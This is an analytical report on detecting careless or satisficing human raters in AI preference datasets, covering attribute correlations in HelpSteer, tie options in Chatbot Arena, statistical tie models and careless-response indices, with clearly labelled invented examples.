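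Tom's alpha is 0.98 and Ruth's is 0.47. The usual rule of thumb is that anything above 0.7 is good, so a project that judged its raters by alpha would keep Tom and retrain Ruth. But Ruth's alpha is low mainly because she gave higher verbosity scores to less helpful responses. This is sensible, since the five attributes were chosen to measure different things.

A high alpha doesn't prove straightlining either. In Celino and Re Calegari's study, the informal chat had the most varied answers and the highest alpha (0.89), though alpha did not differ significantly between versions.

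### Why attributes move together

Ruth's scores for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.95, even though she doesn't straightline. The obvious explanation is that the attributes themselves are correlated, because a false answer is seldom helpful.

Another possibility is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for specific attributes. This can happen even when raters are trying hard. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. A rater impressed by a clear, confident biography may sincerely believe that its dates are right, whereas one who copies the first score to save effort hasn't thought about the dates at all.

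The HelpSteer datasets show how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness. The second dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used stronger models and at least three raters per response. The last column gives agreement between raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
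|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer, raters can't have copied one score across all five attributes very often, or verbosity would correlate much more strongly with helpfulness. They may still have copied scores between helpfulness and correctness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (0.8525²), and adding the other three attributes raises that only to 73.0%.

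Wang and colleagues think the correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses were coherent, which left accuracy as the main difference between them. This is plausible but may not be the full explanation. If a rater's mistakes about helpfulness were unrelated to her mistakes about correctness, disagreement between raters would limit the correlation. If we treat the agreement of 0.79 as the reliability of one rater's scores, the limit is about 0.79 for single raters and 0.92 for averages of three, both below the actual correlation of 0.94.

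Raters who scored a response too high on helpfulness therefore probably tended to score it too high on correctness as well. The halo effect or copying would produce this, but so would overlooking one false claim, which would raise both scores even if the rater judged each attribute honestly. The calculation is approximate and 0.94 is only slightly above the limit for averages, so this is a hint at most.

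Correlations between attributes vary widely in other datasets. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) covers 776 conversations with seven models. Ratings of response quality and task completion correlated at 0.79, and ratings of naturalness and overall satisfaction at 0.63. Averaging over many conversations raises such correlations. Understanding and overall satisfaction correlated at 0.67 across conversations but at 0.95 across the seven models, so model-level correlations are a poor guide to how one rater scores one response.

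*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports correlations between ratings of different attributes on six older text-generation tasks. Most are below 0.5, and the highest is 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. Low correlations don't guarantee that raters were careful, because random scoring also lowers them.

Better evidence that raters distinguish between attributes comes from PRISM, where people scored the response they had chosen on each of the seven attributes. Chen and colleagues averaged these scores for each model and found that models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on the others. But after they removed this general quality from the scores, people who cared more about an attribute still gave higher ratings to models that other participants had scored as strong on it. This pattern would not appear if raters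 had copied one score across all the attributes.

In the same data, people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, which may be a halo effect. But longer responses often do contain more information, and a single question covered both qualities.

### Designs that separate the explanations

Ordinary responses that are well written also tend to be accurate, so researchers need to create responses in which the two qualities are separate. They could write four versions of an answer: true and clear, true and clumsy, false and clear, and false and clumsy. The table shows the correctness and coherence scores three invented raters might give on a five-point scale. The copier scores coherence first and repeats that score for correctness.

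| Version | Judges each separately | Halo effect | Copies the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and clear | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| True and clumsy | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| False and clear | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |
| False and clumsy | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Asking some raters to score correctness first would also help identify copying. A copier's scores would then follow correctness instead of coherence, while a halo rater's should stay much the same. This design can't separate helpfulness from correctness, because a false claim makes most answers less helpful.

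Hosking and colleagues did a rough version of this test when they planted off-topic responses, which workers marked as less factual. This looks more like a halo effect than careless copying, since the workers were choosing which faults to tick.

Another approach is to give each attribute to different raters. One rater's overall impression then can't link the scores, although a cue that influences everyone, such as neat formatting, still can. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a similar method in a text-generation contest, where the organisers collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately to keep the correlation between them low. Workers judging naturalness didn't see the data that the text was supposed to express, so they couldn't mark it down for leaving something out.

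### Why HelpSteer changed its format

In the original HelpSteer, one rater scored each response independently of the others. Wang and colleagues chose this because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the work of comparing every pair grows much faster. For HelpSteer2, they cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce mental effort, and had each rater score both, one after the other. They found that this made the scores better calibrated and reduced "slipshod annotations". They also discarded about half the ratings.

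When collecting the scores, the same project had also asked raters to choose directly between the two responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then released these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* because equal scores can hide a preference. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues kept this format in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

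The extra attributes also did little to improve the reward model. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, a model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0 and one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The five-attribute model did slightly better at telling good chat responses from great ones (85.5 against 84.2). One would expect a small difference if the correctness scores mostly repeat the helpfulness scores.

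### What copied scores teach a reward model

The HelpSteer2 reward model predicts a score for each of a response's five attributes, and training minimises the squared error of each prediction. If raters always give a response the same score on all five attributes, the model learns to predict one number five times. If some raters do this while others rate carefully, it learns to predict roughly the average of all their scores for each attribute.

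Developers then combine the predictions into a single reward. HelpSteer2 used the formula 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Suppose one answer is polished but false, another is clumsy but correct, and the raters who copy one rating across all attributes base it on how well the answer reads. The scores below are invented and use HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4.

| Answer | Careful rater (helpfulness, correctness, coherence) | Reward | Copying rater | Reward |
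|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but false | 1, 1, 4 | 3.25 | 4, 4, 4 | 7.6 |
| Clumsy but correct | 3, 4, 2 | 6.05 | 2, 2, 2 | 3.8 |

If more than about 42% of the ratings come from raters who copy one score to every attribute, the model gives the higher reward to the false answer. The weight on correctness makes this worse, because these raters' correctness scores measure the writing.

HelpSteer2's filters would catch some of these cases. The researchers dropped responses when the remaining raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, and here a careful rater and a copying rater differ by 3 on the false answer. The filter misses cases where all the remaining raters copied, because their scores agree perfectly.

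## Ties, "no preference" and "don't know" options

A rater who can call two responses a tie can avoid the work of choosing between them. The tie may be correct, since two pancake recipes can be equally good. But she may also have read both responses without being able to tell which is better, or she may not have read them. All three cases look the same in the data. Removing the tie option makes them even harder to identify, because each one is then recorded as a vote for one of the responses.

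### "No opinion" in surveys

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Many believe it stops people without a view from inventing one. Satisficing theory predicts that it also lets people who do have a view avoid the effort of working it out.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested these ideas with nine experiments in three household surveys. The "no opinion" option appealed most to people who had little schooling, put little effort into the survey, or answered in secret instead of aloud. People also chose it more often on later questions.

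Leaving out the "don't know" option made answers no less stable over time and no less responsive to changes in the question. If the option had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, leaving it out should have made answers worse on both measures, because those people would have made up answers. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and can cause researchers to miss some real opinions.

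### "Unsure" for raters

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend the opposite for raters of AI outputs. They advise developers to include an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, track how often raters use it, and not penalise them for it. They argue that a rating from someone who is unsure but has to answer may not reflect a preference. They didn't test this advice, but one of their examples illustrates the problem. A model had repeated the user's prompt, and the same rater scored this response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the rater hadn't read it the first time. Without an "unsure" option, raters can easily hide that they haven't judged a response by scoring it near the middle.

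The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Krosnick and colleagues asked whether the option improves the remaining answers, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues want a record of where raters are uncertain. The surveys do count against one part of the advice, which is to treat a high rate of "unsure" as a sign of ambiguous items or unclear criteria, because tired or careless raters could equally be the cause. Comparing raters on the same items would help. If eight raters in ten are unsure about one pair, the problem is probably the pair, but if only one rater is unsure about most pairs, it is probably that rater.

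Whether to force a choice also depends on the kind of judgment. People asked about a tax can often form an opinion by thinking for a moment, which may be why forcing an answer did no harm in the surveys. But a rater can't work out which of two drug doses is correct just by thinking. If she doesn't know and has no time to look it up, she will guess or go by appearance, so a "cannot judge" option seems worth offering for factual pairs. The survey results are a better guide for a choice between two short stories, which raters can judge just by reading, so forcing a choice seems reasonable there.

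Researchers could test whether an "unsure" button encourages satisficing by giving it to a random half of the raters and planting an error in one response of each pair. If the button only replaces guesses, both groups should notice the same number of errors, and the group with the button should cast fewer wrong votes. If it encourages satisficing, the group with the button should notice fewer errors.

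Raters in a hurry also have an incentive to choose "unsure" if it pays the same flat fee as a careful judgment. The eye-tracking study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues avoided this problem because participants who skipped a topic still had to complete the same number of judgments.

### The options that projects offer

Chatbot Arena has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people play two AI-made browser games and vote, has the same four choices and also lets people skip a comparison. Raters for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, could choose a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. The HelpSteer3 form had no tie option. None of these forms has separate options for "equally good" and "I can't tell".

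"Both are bad" seems to measure something different from a tie. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. They describe a voter as rejecting both answers when neither reaches a threshold of acceptable quality. A tie depends only on the difference between the answers. On the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties didn't change. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both years, and the "both are bad" share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

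Growing carelessness doesn't explain this rise well. If voters had become less attentive, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes should have drifted towards one half, but in 2024 it showed no trend. We can't tell from this how many voters were careless all along.

### How often raters tie, and when

The tie rate depends heavily on which votes the analyst counts as ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports ties in 20.4% of 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports 35% for pairs of unrelated models in a log of 1.8 million votes from the same site. The rates probably differ because Bakshi and colleagues count "both are bad" votes as ties, since those made up about 17% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' sample.

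Ties are more common when two models are about equally strong. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among the pairs with the narrowest margins. Similar models also tie more often. Bakshi and colleagues found tie rates of 44% for two versions of the same model and 43% for two sizes of the same model generation. Pairs with more similarly worded answers also tied more often, with a correlation of about 0.4.

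We would expect these patterns from voters who read the answers, because similar answers are more often equally good. But the patterns don't rule out skimming, since two nearly identical 900-word answers that differ in one dose look like a tie to anyone who misses the dose.

Ties on pairs with a known difference are more informative than other ties. In the planted-error experiment by Findeis and colleagues, raters tied 18% of pairs, probably mostly because they hadn't noticed the errors. Ties can also hide preferences, as equal helpfulness scores often did in HelpSteer2.

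The most useful test for satisficing is whether, for the same two models, ties become more common as answers get longer. The public Chatbot Arena log could be used for this test because it includes the length of both answers, tags for prompt difficulty, a code for each voter, and the time of each vote. The gap between a voter's consecutive votes sets an upper limit on how long the second took, so a voter who declares a tie between two 900-word answers twenty seconds after their previous vote can't have read both.

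### Raters who split instead of tying

If four raters all call a pair a tie, each response gets half the credit. Each also gets half if two raters strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, even though no rater thought the responses were equal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted how often raters disagreed about which response was better in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. They left out pairs on which everyone had only slight preferences or none. Raters disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

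The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One response is wordier | 38% | 44% |
| Different formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt is open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences rather than rater error. That is plausible for many pairs, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Taste and shortcuts are hardest to tell apart when answers differ in length or formatting. In one example, the prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. One rater may like detail and another brevity, but they would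 also disagree if one chose the long answer because it looked thorough and the other gave up on it halfway.

Reward models represent ties and splits poorly. On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on majority votes still gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, on average, compared with 79% on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. Its predictions were also about as confident on split pairs as on agreed ones. Since the majority vote on a tied pair favours neither response, the model's higher score for one of them must come from patterns in other pairs, which could include length and formatting.

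### Dropping, halving and modelling ties

Analysts can discard ties, count each as half a win for each side, or use a model that predicts them. Zilinskas and colleagues discarded them, while Chatbot Arena's early rankings and *3D GameDev Arena* counted them as half wins. *3D GameDev Arena* also counts "both bad" votes as half wins and discards skipped comparisons.

The best-known models of ties are both extensions of Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that a judge calls a tie when the difference she perceives is below some threshold. Davidson (1970) gives ties a share of the probability instead. If d is the gap in strength between A and B, then

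P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / D, P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / D, P(tie) = ν / D, where D = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν

The parameter ν (nu) sets how common ties are. When ν is 0, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Ties are most likely when d is 0. The odds of A beating B in a decisive vote don't depend on ν.

Suppose careful raters comparing models A and B would choose A 50% of the time, choose B 30% of the time and call a tie 20% of the time. A's lead, measured as the log of the ratio of wins to losses, is then ln(50/30) = 0.51. Careful raters would split the same way on C and D, which write much longer answers, but one rater in five presses "tie" on that pair without reading. With 1,000 votes per pair, A gets 500 wins, 300 losses and 200 ties, while C gets 400 wins, 240 losses and 360 ties.

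| Treatment of ties | Estimated lead of A over B (all read) | Estimated lead of C over D (one in five unread) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Davidson, separate ν for each pair | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Davidson, one ν for both pairs | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each model has the same effect, on average, as having tied raters flip a coin, so ties on unread items make the two models look closer in strength. Davidson's model avoids this if each pair has its own tie parameter ν, because the extra ties raise ν instead. Here ν is 0.52 for A and B and 1.16 for C and D. With a single ν for both pairs, the model can only account for the extra ties between C and D by rating those two as more alike. It also rates A and B as further apart, although nothing was wrong with their votes.

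Ameli and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena data are consistent with this. Statistical models with one tie parameter had errors of more than 10% when predicting ties, and letting the parameter vary between pairs of language models greatly improved the fit. But language models may simply differ in how often they tie, so the poor fit isn't evidence that raters left items unread.

Dropping ties works in the example only because the unread items were a random sample. If raters skip the pairs hardest to judge, the remaining votes come from easier pairs and exaggerate the lead. Dropping ties also discards real ones. If raters prefer A in ten cases, B in five and see no difference in 85, dropping the ties gives A a 67% win rate.

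How ties are counted affects the size of the gaps between models more than their order. When every model is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model gives the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). Ameli and colleagues found that the top chatbots kept their places whichever statistical model the team used, while the lower ranks moved more. But Bakshi and colleagues estimated that votes between two versions of the same model were as one-sided as if the gap were 37% larger than their scores implied. The figure was 19% when ties counted as half wins, and with Davidson's model it was 21% if "both are bad" votes counted as ties and 43% if they didn't.

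A forced choice records no ties for the analyst to model. If the raters comparing C and D had no tie button, and everyone who would have chosen a tie flipped a coin, C would win 58% of the votes. If the raters who hadn't read the answers instead all chose D because it looked better, D would win 52%.

### Separating the three meanings

The simplest improvement is to give each meaning its own button, because each calls for a different response from the developer.

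| Situation | Button | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | "Equally good" | Train the reward model to score them the same |
| The rater can't tell | "I can't judge this" | Give the pair to someone with more time or knowledge |
| The rater hasn't read them | "Skip" | Discard the answer and reassign the pair |

Whether either response is good enough to use works better as a separate question, since two bad responses can still differ in quality.

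A careless rater has little reason to press "Skip" when she can press "Equally good" instead, particularly if she loses pay for skipping. A follow-up question might catch her, but only if it follows every answer. If the form asks for a reason only after a tie, picking a winner becomes the quickest answer, and raters in a hurry will probably choose whichever response looks better. The form could instead ask all raters to name the biggest difference they noticed, whatever they chose. A rater who has read two long responses can usually name one, even if it didn't matter to her choice.

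Developers could also mix in pairs with known answers. In some, both responses would make the same claims in different words, so a tie would be a sensible answer. In others, one response would contain a planted error, and the form would include a short source passage that exposes it. Raters shouldn't need prior knowledge to spot these errors, so a rater who had enough time and still marked most of these pairs as ties probably isn't reading closely.

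## Finding careless raters from their answers

Developers who buy a finished set of votes can't plant pairs with known answers in it, so they have to judge the raters from the votes alone. Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires, and have devised indices to identify people who probably answered carelessly. Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, puts the share of careless respondents at around 10% on average. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, give a range of 5% to 15%, and say that far more people are careless for part of a survey. Most of the indices depend on a questionnaire asking about the same thing several times, which preference datasets rarely do.

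### Five indices for questionnaires

| Index | How to compute it for one person | Sign of carelessness | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Count the longest series of identical answers | A long run | People who answer at random or in a zigzag |
| Within-person variability | Take the standard deviation of all the answers | A value near 0 | People who answer at random |
| Even–odd consistency | Split each scale (a group of questions about one trait) into even and odd questions, average each half, and correlate the halves across scales | A low correlation | People who skim but get the gist |
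| Agreement on near-synonyms | Correlate the answers within pairs of questions that mean almost the same | A low correlation | People who skim but get the gist |
| Mahalanobis distance | Measure how unusual the combination of answers is, given how other people's answers go together | A large distance | People who tick the middle option throughout |

*careless* (2023), a package for the statistics program R, computes all five.

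Bowling and colleagues show how easily a respondent can break a run of identical answers. Someone who ticks "strongly disagree" 20 times in a row has a run of 20 and a standard deviation of 0. A single "disagree" interrupts the run but raises the standard deviation only to 0.22. Alternating between the two answers leaves no run and gives a standard deviation of 0.51, still far below the maximum of 2.05 for 20 questions on a five-point scale. Run length and standard deviation make sense as indices of carelessness only if the questions cover different topics, since a person can honestly give the same answer to 20 questions about one thing.

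Mahalanobis distance picks up answers that are ordinary one by one but odd together. For two questions, with answers x and y measured in standard deviations from the average and a correlation of r between them, the squared distance is

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose two questions ask whether someone enjoys parties and whether they enjoy company, and the answers have a correlation of 0.8. A person one standard deviation above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 1.1. A person one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a D² of 10. That person may have clicked at random, or may really enjoy parties more than most people do and company less.

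The indices often disagree because some detect answers that are too uniform and others detect answers that are too erratic. Curran notes that people flagged by one method are sometimes less likely to be flagged by another, and recommends applying several methods in series. Goldammer and colleagues (2020) instructed people to answer carelessly and concluded that long runs of identical answers and low variability were ineffective signs of carelessness. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, a published reply, argues that the experiment induced carelessness in a critically flawed way. If the instructions led people to answer haphazardly instead of ticking one column, for example, indices of uniformity would have missed them.

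People can also start carefully and become careless later. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) describes a method for finding a turning point in each person's answers by tracking consistency, variability and speed together. It also extends the longest-run measure to repeating patterns, such as 1-2-3-1-2-3. A similar method would suit long rating sessions, because a developer could keep the votes a rater cast before losing interest.

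Survey researchers often set a minimum time per question, such as two seconds, and assume that anyone who answers faster hasn't read the question. They also plant items with one obvious answer, such as "I work 14 months in a year".

### Why preference votes need different indices

In a preference dataset, each rater typically votes once per pair, and each pair has a different prompt. Even–odd consistency and agreement on near-synonyms can't be calculated without groups of related questions. Mahalanobis distance requires many people to answer the same items, but projects usually divide thousands of pairs among their raters.

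Within-person variability is easy to compute but almost useless for finding careless raters from pairwise choices. If a rater picks the left-hand response with frequency p, the standard deviation of their choices is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when p is one half. A careful rater who sees pairs in random order should come close to that peak, and so should a rater who flips a coin. The index is still useful for detecting straightlining when raters score several attributes.

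The longest run is the only index that carries over almost unchanged. Here it is the longest run of votes for the same side of the screen. If the sides are assigned at random, about 9% of careful raters will pick the same side at least ten times in a row in 100 votes. In a project with 300 careful raters, that is about 26 people. A run of 15 is much better evidence of carelessness, since only about one careful rater in 370 would have one.

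### Four more indices for raters

A rater's **rate of choosing the longer response** is simple to compute from the text of each pair, but hard to interpret on its own because longer responses are often better. It becomes more useful when analysts split the pairs by whether the longer response came from the stronger model. A rater who chooses by length will pick the longer response in both groups.

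**Circular choices** occur when a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who votes at random on all three pairs will do this a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of votes are circular. A rater who always picks the longer response will never make circular choices, but careful raters sometimes will, for example when A is more accurate, B is clearer and C is shorter. Most projects can't use this check because they show each rater only one pair per prompt. Even with ten sets of three pairs, which take 30 votes, a random voter has a 6% chance of making no circular choices.

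A **reliability term** extends the Bradley–Terry model with a number for each rater. The chance that rater r prefers A to B becomes

P(r prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵣ(s_A − s_B)))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models and aᵣ is the rater's reliability. A typical rater has a value of 1 and a coin-flipper has 0. A negative value means that the rater usually prefers the weaker model. Analysts fit the strengths and reliabilities together and can then compare how likely each rater's votes are under different values of a. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models of this kind are available, but object that a single noise term treats a rater with no opinion the same as one whose opinion depends on the wording.

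**Self-agreement** is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Twenty repeats give only a rough measure of a rater's consistency. If a project keeps raters who agree with themselves at least 15 times out of 20, a rater who chooses by coin flip has a 2% chance of being kept. But a rater who would repeat 80% of her choices has a 20% chance of being dropped. In the three-day retest mentioned earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices, and at that rate two raters in three would be dropped.

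Swapping the sides on the second showing also exposes anyone who always clicks left, since they would contradict themselves every time.

### Two indices for an invented rater

Omar has voted on 120 pairs. The analysts know how strong each model is from other people's votes. The pairs cover three gaps in strength between the two models, with 40 pairs at each gap.

| Gap in strength | Expected votes for the stronger model, typical rater | Omar's votes for the stronger model |
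|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 | 29 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 35 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Omar's votes are most likely if his reliability is 0.4. They are over 1,000 times as likely at that value as at 1, and about 50 times as likely as at 0, so he is clearly less reliable than a typical rater but isn't voting at random. If he had cast only 12 votes in the same proportions, they would be about twice as likely at 0.4 as at 1, which is far too little evidence to act on.

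For the second index, suppose the longer response came from the stronger model in half the pairs at each gap. A typical rater who ignored length would pick the longer response in about 60 of the 120 pairs, and 95% of such raters would pick it between 51 and 69 times. Omar picked it 90 times.

| Longer response came from | Omar picked the longer response |
|---|---|
| The stronger model | 50 of 60 |
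| The weaker model | 40 of 60 |

Length seems to sway him a lot, but he also pays some attention to quality, since the two rows differ. We can't tell from these figures whether he is careless, because he may read every word and prefer detail.

### Low effort and the data that workers write

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, tested whether signs of low effort predict worse data. They had 73 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read short Wikipedia passages and write a total of 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about them. Software logged keystrokes and the time spent on each question, excluding time away from the screen. The signs of low effort were short questions, few keystrokes and little time spent, measured in some versions relative to the passage's length.

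The researchers compared several versions of each measure and kept the one that correlated best with workers' scores on cognitive reflection tests, which use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. This gives the measures some psychological basis, but choosing the best of several correlations also makes the measures look stronger than they are.

They then trained models on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on each measure, and tested them on the other workers' questions. For comparison, they trained models on questions from randomly chosen workers.

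| Measure | Accuracy, trained on the third with the strongest signs | Accuracy, trained on random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Low time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Low effort | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The gaps are around three points, and the results for random workers varied by about one point between runs. Hasty workers' questions may well have been worse training material. But moving them into the training data also left the test with questions from more careful workers, which may have been harder. Either effect would lower the score, and testing every model on the same questions would have separated the two.

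Workers did not show significantly more signs of taking shortcuts when passages were longer or when they had already written more questions, although under satisficing theory, difficulty and fatigue should increase satisficing. But the passages were at most 250 words, and workers were asked to write no more than about 32 questions, so the study is a poor test of either effect.

Malaviya and colleagues studied people who write questions. Raters give an analyst much less to work with, since a vote is a single click. Some projects also collect written reasons, and short or repetitive ones would be the closest equivalent sign of low effort.

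### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100, they searched for cases where one person gave very similar items scores at least 15 points apart. They report 136 such cases among 683 candidate pairs (20%), but also that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. Their robustness check found 55% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent, and they don't explain why the 20% figure is so much lower.

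Many of the 136 cases may not be inconsistencies. Only 65 involved the same response to the same prompt, and a rater should score two different responses differently if one is better. Of those 65, 44 also involved the same model, and their scores were 35 points apart on average.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They relied largely on the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges became non-attitudes. A rater who clicked anywhere on the slider to get past a greeting would be classified the same way, so the classification can't distinguish raters who had no opinion from those who made no effort. The cases also can't show how common either problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

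In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems in two different wordings. As a group, raters scored the wording that mentions ignoring alarms 15 points higher, so many of them may have read both prompts and judged that one worse. The prompts are a sentence long, so we can learn little from these results about skimming long answers.

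The researchers then gave each rater an inconsistency ratio. For each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from random sets of that person's own scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the rater scored. The ratios varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios.

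Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and report in their main text that filtering out the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives 17 changed verdicts for panels drawn from the more consistent half and 11 for panels drawn from the less consistent half. The 18.6% fits a dataset of about 150 prompts if it combines both counts, in which case filtering changed the verdict on about 11%. They don't report how many verdicts a random half of the raters would have changed, which is needed to attribute the changes to the filter.

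Worse, the ratio can penalise careful work. Suppose five prompts mention self-harm and three of them are requests for safety advice. A rater who reads closely might score them 5, 10, 95, 90 and 5. One who reacts to the topic might score all five at 95. The second rater is stricter and, with no variance within the theme, looks more consistent. This might explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show how inconsistent the raters who passed attention checks were.

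### Honest raters who look careless

Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 raters are careless, in line with Curran's average. An index that flags 80% of them and 10% of the careful raters will flag 170 people, 90 of whom are careful. Using several indices increases the chance of finding each kind of carelessness, but it also flags more people. Malaviya and colleagues had six measures, and 68% of their workers were in the worst quarter on at least one.

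The reliability term has a more serious flaw, because it measures agreement with other raters. If most raters accept a polished answer with a false date, the few who check the date will disagree with them. If this happens often enough, those few will get low or negative reliabilities, and the model will discount their votes or count them in reverse. The same can happen to people with minority political or cultural views on questions of harm or taste. Agreement is a reasonable measure of care only when most raters can be expected to get the answer right.

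Raters like Omar are harder to judge. A developer could show him some responses padded with repetition, as in the arena experiment proposed earlier. If he stops picking the longer response, he probably wants the extra information, and dropping him would remove a real preference from the data. An index is better for choosing which raters to check this way than for dismissing raters automatically.

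### Whether filtering improves the trained model

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model. For votes cast at random, the potential gain can be roughly estimated. How well a set of votes distinguishes two models depends on the number of votes times the squared distance of the win rate from 50%. In the example from the start of the report, one vote in five was random, which cut A's win rate from 70% to 66%.

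| Votes kept | Number | A's win rate | Number × squared distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 66% | 25.6 |
| Only the careful ones | 800 | 70% | 32.0 |
| Four in five of the careful ones | 640 | 70% | 25.6 |

Filtering out careless raters perfectly would help about as much as collecting 250 extra votes. A filter that also removes one careful vote in five loses that gain. Giving suspect raters less weight would probably be safer than dropping them, because a careful rater flagged by mistake would still count in part.

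Filtering is much more useful against raters who share a shortcut. But checks for self-agreement and circular choices miss these raters, because their answers are consistent. If there are many of them, the reliability term will also be high for them, because they agree with one another.

To test a filter, developers could train one reward model on all the votes, a second on the votes the filter keeps, and a third on a random subset of the same size as the second. They could then compare the three on pairs where a verified fact settles which response is better. A test set built from the votes of the raters the filter kept would favour the second model even if the filter had removed only minority tastes.

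### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also avoid the reading by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict. International Business Times Australia reported that contractors lost their jobs for using AI on ChatGPT training work. Firings are a poor guide to how common this is because they include only the people who were caught.

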